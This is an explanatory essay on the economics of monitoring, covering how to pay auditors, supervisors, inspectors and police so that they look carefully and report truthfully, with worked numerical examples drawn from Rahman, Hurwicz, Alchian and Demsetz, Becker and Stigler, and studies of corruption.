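# Who monitors the monitor? Incentives for a monitor who is also an agent

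## Why is a monitor hard to motivate?

A monitor is a person or system whose job is to watch others and report what they did. Auditors, factory foremen, police internal-affairs units and airport baggage screeners are all monitors. Owners and governments rely on monitors because they cannot watch everyone themselves, but this works only if the monitors look carefully and report truthfully. Monitors have their own interests, and often nobody watches them. Economists have argued over how to pay them since at least 1972, when Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz raised the question in a paper on the nature of the firm.

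The models have three parties. The *principal* sets the rules and the pay, and the other two act on its behalf. The *agent* does work that the principal cannot observe directly. The *monitor* observes the agent and reports to the principal. The monitor is also an agent, because the principal cannot see how hard it looked, and this is the main reason it is hard to motivate.

*Moral hazard* is the temptation to act against the principal's wishes when the principal cannot observe the act. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a simple form of a condition from the economist Bengt Holmström. An effort is worth making for the group when the value it adds exceeds its cost, but a self-interested agent makes the effort only when its own share of that value exceeds the cost.

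Rules are *incentive-compatible* if each party does best by obeying and reporting truthfully, given that the others do. Obedience and truthful reporting are then an *equilibrium*, a set of plans, one for each party, such that nobody gains by changing only their own plan. The condition that the others do the same matters a good deal in monitoring. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) studies teams whose members evaluate one another's work. A member of such a team may be reluctant to make an effort if she doubts that her evaluator will, because an evaluator who has learned nothing cannot tell good work from bad.

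### Ann, Bob and the till

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) illustrates the problem with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to tally the till every night and tell her whether the cash matches the bills. She is too busy to check for herself. A sales rep would be easier to pay, because Ann could count the sales. Bob gives her only a report, and only he knows whether he did any counting before he made it. Rahman compares him to airport X-ray inspectors, who alone know whether they are studying the bags or daydreaming.

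Rahman's story has no figures, so suppose that tallying costs Bob $10 in time and tedium, and that the till does not match on one night in five. Hearing about a mismatch is worth $100 to Ann, who can then recover the money and prevent a repeat, so a tally is worth $20 a night to her on average. Both would gain if Ann paid Bob any amount between $10 and $20 for each tally.

Ann might offer Bob a flat wage of $16, or a bonus of $80 each time he reports a mismatch, or a bonus of $20 each time he reports none. If Bob does his job, all three cost her the same $16 a night on average. What Bob keeps, after subtracting the cost of any tallying, is this:

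| Contract | Bob tallies and tells the truth | Bob skips the tally and gives the best-paid report |
|---|---|---|
| $16 whatever he reports | $6 | $16 |
| $80 for reporting a mismatch | $6 | $80 |
| $20 for reporting no mismatch | $6 | $20 |

Under the flat wage, Bob saves $10 of trouble by not checking and loses nothing. Raising the wage to $160 would not help, since he collects it whether or not he checks. Under the bonus for mismatches, he reports one every night, and a larger bonus only makes lying more profitable. The bonus for reporting no mismatch also fails, but this is harder to notice. Bob tells Ann every night that the till is fine, and he is right on four nights out of five, so an occasional spot check would usually support him even though his reports contain no information.

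The $6 in the middle column is a *rent*, which is pay beyond what a party needs to accept the job. Bob would have accepted for $10. Principals often have to pay such rents to the people they employ, but in these three contracts Ann would pay one and get nothing in return.

Ann can't rely on the threat of a fine instead, because Bob's savings and the law both limit how low his pay can go. Economists call such a limit on how much a party can be made to pay or lose *limited liability*, and Ichihashi and colleagues model it by requiring that no payment to an agent be negative. Even without this limit, Ann couldn't fine Bob for lying, because she has no way of knowing that a report was false.

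A more elaborate pay scale would not help either if it depends only on Bob's report. Bob can read the scale, choose the report that pays most, and send it without opening the till. If he counts and reports honestly, his expected pay is an average of the payments on the scale, which cannot exceed the highest one, and counting costs him $10. A contract that works must therefore depend on some other fact as well. Rahman's contract ties Bob's pay to something that Ann knows and Bob can learn only by counting.

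The argument also depends on Bob's report being *soft evidence*, meaning that he can claim anything. A monitor can hide *hard evidence* but can't forge it. If a mismatch left a sealed printout that Bob could throw away but not fake, the $80 bonus would motivate him, because he could collect it only by tallying and finding a mismatch. He would tally whenever the bonus multiplied by the chance of a mismatch covered his cost, which here means any bonus above $50.

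### The case for flat pay

Economic research on *subjective evaluation* arrives at a contract much like the flat wage, even though the flat wage looks like the least promising of the three. This research studies judgements of performance that no outsider, such as a court, can verify, as when only a boss can tell how good an analyst's work is. In these models, the boss is both the principal and the monitor. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003) works out the case of a single evaluation. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) and *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs, 2005) cover lasting relationships.

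A boss has a reason to lie about a worker's performance unless every rating costs her the same amount. Georgiadis proves this central step in *Module 6*, a set of lecture notes on MacLeod's model. Suppose the boss must pay out $100 after a good rating and $80 after a poor one. She saves $20 by calling the work poor, whatever she saw. If the good rating were cheaper, she would always call the work good.

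The worker must lose something after a poor rating, or he won't make an effort. If the boss's payment stays the same while the worker's falls, the difference must go to someone else. Economists call this "money burning", and Fuchs gives the example of baseball clubs that fine their players and give the money to charity. Suppose effort costs the worker $10 and raises the chance of a good result from 30% to 80%. A $20 penalty for a bad result is then just enough to make him work, because effort cuts his chance of paying it from 70% to 20%, which saves him $10 on average. But even a worker who makes the effort gets a bad result 20% of the time, so the penalty burns $4 a round on average.

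Later work softened this conclusion but kept the constraint on the boss. In lasting relationships, the parties don't have to burn money, because a quarrel or a dismissal destroys value for both. *Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations* (Lang, 2023) shows that random pay can also replace money burning when the worker dislikes risk more than the boss does, because a gamble can cost the boss as much as a sure wage but be worth less to the worker.

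Fuchs also suggests a way to avoid this waste. The boss can hire a supervisor, like Bob, on a fixed wage to rate the worker and set his pay. Because the supervisor's own pay doesn't depend on the rating, the worker can believe that she will report honestly. Fuchs adds that the worker or the boss might try to bribe her.

Rahman's objection is more basic. All of these models let the supervisor observe performance for free, and he points out that their contract breaks down if observing is costly, "no matter how small this cost." Flat pay makes the supervisor indifferent between telling the truth and lying, and the theory assumes that she then tells the truth. But if looking costs her even one cent, she is better off not looking, because her wage is the same either way.

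A cent may not matter much to real supervisors. The models leave out how a supervisor would feel about neglecting her duty. If she would feel $2 worse for neglecting it, she will carry out an inspection that costs her $1 even on a flat wage, but not one that costs her $10. The problem of motivating a monitor is therefore most serious where careful inspection is slow, tedious or dangerous, and less serious where the monitor can hardly help seeing what happened.

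### Four temptations

So far Bob has been lazy, and has lied only when lying earned him more. A monitor can fail a principal in other ways too, and a contract that removes one temptation may strengthen another.

*Not looking* is ordinary moral hazard on the monitor's side. It needs no malice and no accomplice, and the principal may never notice it.

A monitor who has not looked must still hand something in, and so often *invents a report*. Ichihashi and colleagues assume very little about what a shirker will make up, so in their model the choice belongs to an imaginary extra player, the "noisemaker", whose moves nobody can predict. A monitor may also look carefully and then lie because they gain from it. In *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, Strulovici's (2020) condition for preventing false accusations is that a monitor who makes one must expect a punishment larger than the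 reward for accusing.

*Selling silence* requires a guilty party with money. Suppose a waiter causes the mismatches by taking $40 from the till. If nobody reports him, he ends up $40 better off than an honest waiter. If Bob reports him, he loses the money and some of his shifts, and ends up $60 worse off than an honest waiter. Bob's silence is therefore worth $100 to him. If Bob gets an $80 bonus for proof of a mismatch, any bribe between $80 and $100 leaves both men better off than an honest report would. If Bob gets a flat wage instead, a bribe of $1 could be enough. Strulovici's second condition rules out such deals by requiring the monitor's reward for finding evidence to be larger than the punishment of the person he exposes.

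Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. Ann can prevent the bribe by paying Bob more than $100 for each mismatch he reports, which is safe if his evidence is hard. If it is soft, the payment also rewards him for accusing an innocent waiter. Ann then needs a penalty for false accusations that is larger than the payment, and another monitor, with the same incentive problem, to establish which accusations were false.

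The fourth temptation is *steering the outcome*, which arises when the monitor cares about what the principal will do with the report. *Middle Managers and Performance Evaluations* (2023) describes a middle manager whose pay cannot depend on the evaluations she writes. She still gains when her subordinate works harder, for instance because better results bring her better offers from other employers, but the firm pays his wages. She therefore wants him to have the strongest possible incentives, whatever they cost the firm. Flat pay does not prevent this, because she cares about the consequences of the report and not about any payment for it. A monitor with this motive may still be diligent, as Bob would be if he counted the till accurately every night and then blamed whichever waiter he wanted gone.

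### Nothing to find

Suppose Ann has dealt with most of these problems, so that Bob's evidence is hard, he takes no bribes, and he has no favourites among the waiters. He still has to find it worthwhile to look, which depends on how often there is a mismatch to find. A $50 bonus covered his cost when there was a mismatch one night in five. If there is one only every hundredth night, the bonus has to be $1,000. If the waiters never steal or make a mistake, no bonus is large enough, because Bob would never collect it.

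Rahman makes the same point with a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson, both of whom would rather avoid effort. If Robinson monitors, he sees whether Friday worked; if he rests, what he sees is no more informative than a coin toss. If Friday always works, Robinson can give the right answer without looking, so he rests. But then Friday's pay can no longer depend on what Friday does, so Friday stops working. Perfect behaviour by the agent is not an equilibrium when monitoring takes effort and only the monitor sees the result. This can happen even if Robinson is honest, since his report that Friday worked was true as long as Friday believed someone was watching.

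In the restaurant example, the waiter instead steals on some nights and Bob looks on some nights. Suppose Bob gets an $80 bonus for proving a mismatch, and only the waiter's theft can cause one. Bob finds it worth looking only if the waiter steals on at least one night in eight, because an eighth of $80 is the $10 that a tally costs him. The waiter is willing to stay honest only if Bob looks on at least two nights in five, where the risk of losing $60 balances the chance of gaining $40. In equilibrium both act at exactly these rates, choosing at random so that neither can predict what the other will do on a given night. If the waiter stole less often, Bob would stop looking, and the waiter could then steal every night. Stealing more often would lead Bob to look every night, and the waiter would have to stop.

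If Ann doubles the bonus to $160, theft falls to one night in sixteen, but no finite bonus brings it to zero. Bob looks no more often than before, because how often he looks depends on the waiter's gains and losses, which have not changed.

A monitor's skill can decline for a related reason. *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020) models a monitor whose ability to detect manipulation is uncertain and needs investment to maintain. The agent learns about that ability by manipulating and seeing whether he is caught. As long as he isn't, belief in the monitor's ability falls, which emboldens him and discourages her from investing. She lets her ability decay, although she could have prevented manipulation forever. Reputation drives this decline even though there is wrongdoing to find, whereas in Rahman's model the cause was the lack of anything to discover.

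## Must every guardian have another guardian?

Ann could hire Carol to check whether Bob counts the till. But Carol would have the same reasons as Bob to skip the work and report that all is well, so Ann might then want someone to check on Carol. The Roman poet Juvenal thought that husbands who put their wives under guard couldn't trust the guards either, and he asked who would guard the guards. But in Plato's *Republic*, written about five centuries earlier, Socrates remarks that the guardians of the city must never get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

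*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), a Nobel lecture in economics, applies Juvenal's question to *mechanism design*, the study of how to choose rules that lead self-interested people to a result the designer wants. Hurwicz had helped to found the field. Economists in it often assumed that somebody would enforce the rules, and he asked who that could be. He found little reason in the newspapers to share Glaucon's confidence that a guardian needs no guardian. He cited a 1998 *Wall Street Journal* story about court-appointed guardians who squandered their wards' assets. The courts had trouble overseeing these guardians, and watchdog groups were trying to improve the courts.

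If a guardian behaves only when somebody watches him, he needs a second-level guardian, who needs a third-level guardian, and so on. No society has an infinite supply of guardians. Hurwicz notes that one guardian may watch several others, but this only delays running out of guardians. Somebody at the top then goes unwatched and misbehaves. The guardian below him has nothing to fear and misbehaves too, as do the guardians at each lower level.

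This argument depends on three assumptions: that every guardian misbehaves unless watched, that only another guardian can watch, and that each guardian needs a new one. Hurwicz looks for cases where at least one of these assumptions is false.

### Legal and illegal moves

Some economists argued that well-designed rules need no enforcement because a *Nash equilibrium* enforces itself. Hurwicz disagreed because the usual argument compares a player's plan only with other plans that the rules allow. A player who would gain nothing from switching to another legal plan might still gain from an illegal one.

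He therefore distinguished two games. The *legal game* contains only the moves the rules permit. The *true game* contains everything the players can actually do, legal or not, and what would happen if they did it. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, gives the example of chess. Either player could grab the other's king, although the rules include no such move. Players usually don't, because it would harm their reputation outside the game.

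The difference matters for Bob even when his evidence is hard. With the $80 bonus for each sealed printout of a mismatch, he earns an average of $6 a night if he keeps to the rules. But he is alone with the till, so he could take $50, count what is left, and hand Ann a genuine printout of the mismatch he caused. He would make $120 that night from the $50 and the $80 bonus, less $10 for his effort, which is $114 more than his average for keeping to the rules. To deter him, Ann must make his expected penalty greater than $114, which requires someone to find out who took the money.

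Hurwicz adds that the usual argument assumes the promised outcomes will follow. Bob's calculation depends on Ann paying him. A pension law likewise depends on staff who can check which applicants qualify, and on money to pay those who do.

### What counts as successful enforcement?

Hurwicz considers rules successfully enforced when the outcomes of the true game make illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. On the strictest reading, every illegal strategy must be worse than some legal strategy whatever the other players do. He thought this was too demanding, because even a normally law-abiding person may not want to obey the law when everyone else is breaking it. In the lecture he called for a weaker definition but did not state one. Trockel (2019), in *Social Design*, reports the weaker definition from Hurwicz's 1998 draft, which requires the legal game and the true game to have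 the same Nash equilibria. Myerson instead proposes that each player's best strategies must be legal whenever he expects the others to obey the law.

The same office can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Imagine two inspectors who can each take a $100 bribe. An honest inspector refuses the bribe and reports a colleague who takes one, which costs the colleague $300. A corrupt inspector reports nobody. Taking the bribe leaves an inspector $200 worse off if his colleague is honest and $100 better off if his colleague is corrupt. Under Myerson's test the rules are enforced, because neither inspector gains by taking a bribe if the other is honest. They fail the strict test, and they also fail the 1998 test, because the true game has a second equilibrium in which both take bribes.

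The same pay and penalties can support an honest office or a corrupt one, depending on what the inspectors expect of each other. Myerson does not regard this as a defect of his definition. He argues that a constitution also depends on a shared understanding of what its rules are and who has the authority to enforce them.

### Guardians at the end of the chain

One way to end the chain is to replace a guardian with a *physical device*. Hurwicz mentions car park devices that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by an unauthorised exit, and tribes in Washington state that punished offenders by leaving them on an island without a boat, too far from shore to swim back. A device has no interests, so nobody has to motivate it. But it must respond to the offence itself, and a device like a tyre spike cannot detect that an auditor has skimmed the accounts. Somebody must also maintain the spikes or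 take the offender to the island, and that person could be lazy or corrupt. Devices still help if checking them occasionally is easier than supervising a guard on every shift. Hurwicz thought them perhaps the least important of his examples.

Hurwicz put more weight on *intervenors*, guardians who want to uphold the rules and have the power to make lower-level guardians behave. That power may come from office, money, charisma or public respect. One intervenor at the top can be enough, because a supervisor who expects her to dismiss him for corruption has a reason to discipline the guards below him. Glaucon, in effect, assumed that all guardians were intervenors, while Juvenal's question suggests that none are. Hurwicz believed that intervenors exist but may be rare, and gave the example of judges who honestly try to apply the constitution as they understand it.

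This solution makes a strong assumption about motives, that the intervenor does not want to break the rules herself. She must also find out what the guardians below her are doing, which honesty alone does not guarantee. Strulovici adds that other people must believe she is honest. In his example, two laboratories test an athlete's blood one after the other, and the second uses the last remaining sample. If everyone trusts the second laboratory, the authorities can hold the first accountable for any discrepancy, which gives the first a reason to test carefully. If everyone thinks the second laboratory is corrupt, its result is useless as a check, even if the laboratory is honest.

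Hurwicz argued that ambition can sometimes serve the same purpose as intervenors, because he did not want his case to depend on them. The members of one agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting operation, in which investigators secretly give suspects a chance to break the law, and prosecuted the corrupt members. These officials were unelected, but the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Hurwicz thought it reasonable to conclude that they had acted out of self-interest.

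A sting gives officials better information, because they staged the offence and know that it took place. Rahman later built a contract around covert tests of this kind. The officials' motive to expose corruption is less secure, because a career must be worth more to them than a share of the bribes, and whoever decides on promotions must want the corruption exposed. If promotion went to the people who passed the most money upwards, ambition would worsen the corruption. Officials who advance by exposing scandals may also have little interest in preventing them quietly.

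Voters can be the last guardians when officials are elected. Suppose the police and their supervisors are corrupt or ineffective. If the supervisors are elected, citizens can vote them out, which gives the supervisors a reason to make the police do their job. Citizens want this because the law protects them from dangerous people. No higher guardian is needed, since the voters who oversee the supervisors are also the people the police protect. In his 1998 draft, which Trockel quotes, Hurwicz compared this structure to the separation of powers.

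Hurwicz says the elections must be free. Voters must also want the rule enforced, and he suggests that society's attitudes may have made Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, unenforceable. He says much less about how voters learn that the police are corrupt. According to Strulovici, the average citizen has to rely on officials and journalists, who may have reasons to lie, and the guilty may destroy documents or intimidate witnesses. Voters therefore need monitors too. Hurwicz did not formally model how the public disciplines its enforcers, but later economists did.

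### Three guards in a circle

Hurwicz's smallest example has three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so everyone has a guardian without a fourth person. Hurwicz says that the circle works if "watching" means producing truthful behaviour.

This condition assumes away most of the problem. Having three monitors like Bob watch each other in a circle does not make watching less tedious or lying harder. Hurwicz does not say what the guards earn, what a negligent guard loses, or how one guard can tell that another was watching.

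Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that the guards can also collude, because each has indirect control over his own monitor. Suppose guard 1 steals $300 and gives $100 to each of the others. Guard 2 should report the theft. If he keeps quiet, guard 3 should report him, and if guard 3 also keeps quiet, guard 1 should report guard 3. But guard 1 is the thief, so this last check fails when the treasure's owner needs it. Guard 1 can also threaten guard 3 with a bad report unless guard 3 is lenient with guard 2. A chain of new monitors avoids this loop, but Strulovici proves that deals between neighbours can defeat the chain too.

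Myerson also points out that guard 3 cannot judge whether guard 2 was right to clear guard 1 without learning something about what guard 1 did. He concludes that members of such a circle need to judge one another collectively, for instance in a court or council where they all hear the evidence.

A circle can still work under conditions that economists can state exactly. In *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, Levine and Modica (2016) model a group whose members choose an action, such as whether to contribute to a common cause, and then audit one another around a ring. In the first round, each member checks whether a neighbour did what the group agreed. In later rounds, each checks whether the neighbour carried out the previous audit. A bad result leads to punishment, but the results are noisy, so even a diligent auditor is sometimes punished.

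If the members knew which round would be the last, nobody would audit in that round, because nobody would check them afterwards. Nobody would then audit in the round before it either, and so on back to the first. The group avoids this by ending the rounds at random. Suppose an audit costs $10, a punishment costs $100, and skipping an audit raises the chance of a bad result from 10% to 50%. If another round is certain, skipping saves $10 but adds $40 to the expected punishment. The members will therefore audit as long as the chance of another round is at least one in four. At that rate, five more rounds follow only about once in a thousand times, so the group rarely has to do much checking even though the rounds have no fixed end.

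In the basic model, members choose only whether to audit and cannot invent a result or sell their silence, so the model does not resolve Strulovici's objection. The group also chooses which behaviour to enforce. Levine and Modica have in mind groups such as farm lobbies, whose members benefit from one another's contributions, but three guards who had agreed to rob the treasure could use the same circle to punish any guard who refused to take part. A circle is therefore more promising when its members want the rule kept than when they watch something for an outsider.

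Hurwicz claimed only that enforcement is sometimes possible, and he warned that self-interest will not always produce honest behaviour. To show that the regress is not inevitable, he needed just one case in which it stops, and the sting operation is a plausible one. But Ann needs more help than this, and the lecture contains neither a contract she could offer Bob nor the exact conditions under which ambition, voters or a circle of guards would keep him honest.

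## Does it help to give the monitor a share of the profit or a well-paid job to lose?

Bob earns a flat wage, so he loses nothing by neglecting the till. Two proposals from the 1970s would give a monitor like him something to lose. In 1972, Alchian and Demsetz argued that the monitor should own the business, so that careless monitoring reduces her own profit. Two years later, Becker and Stigler, writing about police and other law enforcers, proposed paying them so well that they would not risk dismissal.

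### The monitor as owner

Alchian and Demsetz start from *team production*, in which several people make something together and nobody can tell from the result how much each person contributed. In their example, two men lift heavy cargo into a truck, and the loaded truck doesn't show how hard each man lifted.

Suppose four movers run a business and share the revenue equally. Together they earn $200 a day if they all take it easy. Each mover who works hard adds $100 to the revenue, but the effort costs him the equivalent of $60. His share of that $100 is only $25, so all four take it easy and earn $50 each. If they all worked hard, each would have $90 left after the cost of his effort.

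Alchian and Demsetz's remedy is for one person to specialise in watching the others. Suppose Dora takes this job, and the trouble of watching each mover is equivalent to losing $15. She pays each mover $120 if he works hard and nothing if he doesn't. A hard-working mover now has $60 left after his effort, $10 more than before. Dora pays the four movers $480 of the $600 revenue and has $60 left after the trouble of watching them.

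On a fixed salary, Dora would save $60 of trouble by not watching the movers. As the owner, she saves $15 for each mover she stops watching, but loses $100 of revenue if he then slacks off. Economists call her the *residual claimant*, the person who keeps what is left after everyone else has been paid. In Alchian and Demsetz's account, she also has the right to observe the others' work, negotiate their contracts, hire and dismiss them, and sell her position. They thought this bundle of rights defined the owner of a classical capitalist firm.

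### Why an owner might under-report effort

Dora's profit gives her a reason to find out who worked hard, but no reason to admit it. If the movers' pay depends only on her word, she can claim that they all took it easy and keep the $480 she owes them, like the boss who saves money by calling good work poor. She would make this claim whatever she saw, so she no longer has a reason to watch. Movers who expect this won't work hard. Rahman makes this objection to Alchian and Demsetz, arguing that if the monitor Robinson owned the firm, he would never confirm that Friday had worked, because he would then have to pay Friday himself.

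The objection is weaker if Dora needs the same movers tomorrow. She gains $540 by cheating them once, $480 in wages and $60 in trouble saved. If they then leave for good, she loses $60 every day after that. She therefore does better by being honest if she expects the business to last more than nine further days.

This calculation assumes that the movers can recognise cheating. If Dora sometimes mistakes hard work for slacking, a mover who loses his pay can't tell whether she lied or was mistaken. Rahman notes that repeated dealings never completely remove the temptation to under-report, as long as the owner values money today more than money later.

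### Holmström's outsider

Dora could avoid arguments about effort by tying pay to revenue, which everyone can count. Holmström (1982) proved that this cannot work if the team always shares out exactly what it earns. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the theorem for a team whose revenue rises smoothly with each member's effort.

Effort is efficient when a little more of it would add as much revenue as it costs. A member will choose that level only if he gains a full dollar from each extra dollar the team earns. If *x* is revenue and *sᵢ(x)* is member *i*'s share of it, efficient effort requires *sᵢ′(x)* = 1 for every member. But if the shares always add up to *x*, their slopes must add up to 1. Four movers would need to gain four dollars between them from each extra dollar the team earns, but their shares can rise by only one dollar in total.

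Holmström's solution is to bring in an outsider, the principal, who keeps the money when the team falls short. She promises each mover $120 if revenue reaches $600, and nothing if it doesn't. A mover who takes it easy saves $60 of effort but loses $120, so he works hard without being watched if he expects the others to work hard too. The movers couldn't run this scheme themselves, because after a bad day they would rather share the $500 than give it up. Holmström's principal therefore has to *break the budget*, which means taking money out of the team when it misses its target, whereas Alchian and Demsetz's owner had to measure each person's effort.

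The scheme is fragile, however. If a mover expects a colleague to slack, his own effort can't bring revenue up to the target, so he slacks too. The outsider also earns more when the team misses the target, keeping $500 of the revenue if one mover slacks and $120 if they all work. She could secretly pay a mover $200 to slack and still gain $180, while the other three would work and go unpaid.

*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that Holmström's result for people who are indifferent to risk does not hold in general for people who dislike it. Dislike of risk makes a new contract possible, which Rasmusen calls a "massacre". It punishes every member but one when revenue is low, so the money can stay within the team. Suppose the movers agree to share $600 equally, but to draw lots for the whole revenue if it falls short. A mover who slacks gets a one-in-four chance of $500,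 worth $125 on average. If he works, he gets $90 for certain after the cost of his effort, and he will prefer this if he dislikes risk enough.

Better measurement can also make an outsider unnecessary. *Joint Production in Teams* gives a condition under which a team can almost always reach efficient effort while sharing out everything it earns. For four movers who each choose only how hard to work, two separate measures of output, such as loads delivered and items broken, are enough. Then a bad result will usually show that at least one mover could not have caused it alone, and the team can give that mover the money the others forfeit.

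All these schemes need results that everyone can verify, but Bob's work produces only a report. In Rahman's example, Robinson and Friday are both paid if the news about Friday's work is good, and neither is paid if it is bad. This works when the news is public. Resting saves Robinson $1 of effort, but it makes good and bad news equally likely, so he loses an average of $1 from his $2 payment. If only Robinson sees the news, he rests and reports that it was good.

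### Hiring a supervisor

If Dora would cheat the movers when judging their work herself, she might do better to hire someone else to judge it. Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, compares a principal who monitors with one who hires a supervisor. The supervisor is no better at monitoring than the principal, and neither can commit to doing it. Strausz still finds delegation profitable, for two reasons.

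He calls the first the *incentive effect*, meaning that delegation lets the principal adjust incentives more precisely. Suppose a mover receives his $120 unless somebody proves that he slacked, and he can't see whether anyone is watching. If Dora watches, she can gain only the $120 she saves by not paying him. Watching costs her $15, so it is worthwhile only if the mover slacks at least one day in eight. She would have to raise his wage to strengthen her own motive to watch.

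A supervisor's reward can be set separately. If Dora pays the supervisor $600 for proof of slacking, watching is worthwhile even if the mover slacks only one day in forty. The mover must still expect to be watched on half of all days for the risk of losing $120 to balance the $60 of effort he saves by slacking. The rewards cost Dora $7.50 a day on average, the same as the trouble of watching half the time herself. Slacking falls from 12.5% of days to 2.5%, which raises revenue by an average of $10 a day and the mover's pay by $6, so Dora gains $4.

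The second reason is the *commitment effect*. Delegation makes more kinds of wage contract credible. For example, if Dora promised a bonus for proof of hard work and then found the proof herself, she would want to hide it to avoid paying, but a supervisor rewarded for producing the proof would hand it over.

A $600 reward could also tempt the supervisor and the mover to stage some slacking and split the money. Strausz finds that the risk of such deals limits rewards and weakens the commitment effect, but that delegation is still profitable because of the incentive effect.

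The supervisor's findings are private in Strausz's model, but Rahman groups that model with ones in which others can verify what a monitor saw. Both descriptions can be true if the supervisor has hard evidence, like Bob's sealed printout.

### Enforcers who keep the fines

Police forces and public inspectorates have no profit to share, but Becker and Stigler proposed something close to profit-sharing. Private firms would investigate offences, prosecute the offenders and keep the fines. A firm that lost a case would pay the defendant's legal expenses. Landes and Posner (1974) describe and criticise this proposal in *The Private Enforcement of Law*. England relied on a similar system of bounties for centuries before gradually abandoning it in the nineteenth century.

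Landes and Posner's main objection is that competing firms would enforce the law too much. Suppose an offence does $100 of harm. The state could catch every offender and fine each one $100, or catch one in ten and fine him $1,000. The average penalty is the same, but the second policy saves money on detection. A private firm that keeps the $1,000, however, has a reason to spend up to that amount on catching one more offender, even though the offence did only $100 of harm.

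An enforcement firm with no competitors may instead enforce too little. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* examines an enforcer who earns a reward for each detection and knows that strong deterrence would reduce its revenue. Landes and Posner also assume that enforcers convict only the guilty, which is hard to guarantee when enforcers profit from convictions and the evidence is soft.

### A job worth keeping

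Becker and Stigler's other proposal is to leave enforcement to salaried officials but pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, which economists call an *efficiency wage*. Olken's teaching slides, *Corruption Lecture*, give a short version of the model.

Let *w* be an inspector's wage, *v* the wage she could earn in another job, *b* the bribe on offer, and *p* the chance that her employer catches her if she takes it. An honest inspector earns *w*. If she takes the bribe and gets away with it, she has *w* + *b*. If her employer catches her, she loses both the job and the bribe and earns *v*. Honesty pays at least as well when

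*w* ≥ *pv* + (1 − *p*)(*w* + *b*),

which rearranges to

*w* − *v* ≥ *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The left side is the wage premium. It must be at least as large as the bribe multiplied by the odds of getting away with it. Suppose the inspector could earn $4,000 a month elsewhere and the bribe is $1,000:

| Chance of detection | Premium needed | Monthly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 20% | $4,000 | $8,000 |
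| 10% | $9,000 | $13,000 |
| 1% | $99,000 | $103,000 |

The wage premium needed to deter misconduct depends on what the inspector gains from it, not on the harm it does, so some very harmful lapses are cheap to deter. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* describes the Peach Bottom nuclear power plant, where operators often slept in the control room. The plant was expected to stay closed for more than 20 months, and replacement power cost its owners about $14 million a month. If a nap is worth $50 to an operator and the chance of detection is 10%, a premium of $450 a shift would be enough to deter it.

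A lasting job needs a much smaller premium, because an inspector who is dismissed also loses her future premiums. With a 20% chance of detection, she must have $4,000 to lose. A premium of $100 a month is enough if she expects to stay for 40 months. But if she knows when she will retire, she has only $100 at stake in her last month. Becker and Stigler therefore added a pension that she would forfeit for misconduct. A $4,000 pension would keep her honest through her last month.

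The prospect of future bribes can deter corruption in the same way as future wages, since a dismissed official loses both. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012), in *Corruption Dynamics*, studied an Indian job-creation programme in which officials stole money by claiming wages for workers who did not exist. When the legal daily wage rose, officials could steal more from projects that paid by the day. They then stole less from projects that paid by the piece, apparently to protect their chance of stealing more later. Niehaus and Sukhtankar estimate that this caution reduced the total effect of the wage increase on theft by about 64%.

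### Selling the job

A large premium gives the inspector a rent at the public's expense. Becker and Stigler suggested recovering it by selling her the job. In the example, she would pay $4,000 when she started and earn it back through the premium, so over time she would make no more than in another job. The fee works as a *bond*, a deposit she loses if she is dismissed.

In theory, this makes deterrence almost free. If an audit costs $500, auditing an inspector in 1% of months instead of 20% cuts the average monthly cost from $100 to $5, and a larger bond makes up for the lower risk of detection. Becker made the same point about crime in 1968, arguing that the cheapest deterrent combines a tiny chance of detection with a very large penalty.

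Few inspectors could pay $99,000 to start work. Another reason to keep bonds small, according to Olken, is that a high entry fee encourages the state to dismiss workers without cause. The state could accuse an honest inspector, keep her money and sell the job again. Dora has the same motive to find fault with her movers, and so does Holmström's outsider. Giving forfeited bonds to a charity would remove this motive, but someone would still have to decide fairly when an inspector deserved to lose one.

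### Who catches the monitor?

The wage premium also depends on somebody detecting misconduct. The premium needed grows without limit as the chance of detection falls towards zero, and no wage is high enough if nobody ever checks.

A study of public hospitals in Buenos Aires suggests that wages and checks work together. *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) tracks the prices that hospitals paid for basic supplies during a crackdown that began in 1996. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months, when monitoring was most intense, and then rose to about 10% below their original level. In the estimates that Olken reproduces, purchasing officers' wages made a clear difference only in the second phase, when checks were less strict. In that phase, an officer whose pay was 10% higher relative to her outside options cut prices by about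 a further 2%. This fits the model, in which strict monitoring deters even badly paid officers, while moderate monitoring works better on those with more to lose.

Detection may depend on colleagues who are themselves corrupt. Olken considers an office in which the chance of detection equals the share of officials who are honest. With a premium of $4,000 and a bribe of $1,000, an inspector stays honest if fewer than 80% of her colleagues take bribes. Above that level, too few honest colleagues remain to catch her, and she takes bribes too. A temporary crackdown can therefore reduce corruption permanently if it brings the share of corrupt officials below the threshold.

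A forfeitable pension works only if people report misconduct and others act on the reports. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies the theory of efficiency wages to police pensions. New Jersey requires "honorable service" from police officers and firefighters who claim a public pension. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller found that weaknesses in the retirement process had allowed 21 members to evade timely reviews of their service. Even when the pension board had a member's full disciplinary history, some of its decisions appeared "inconsistent or illogical".

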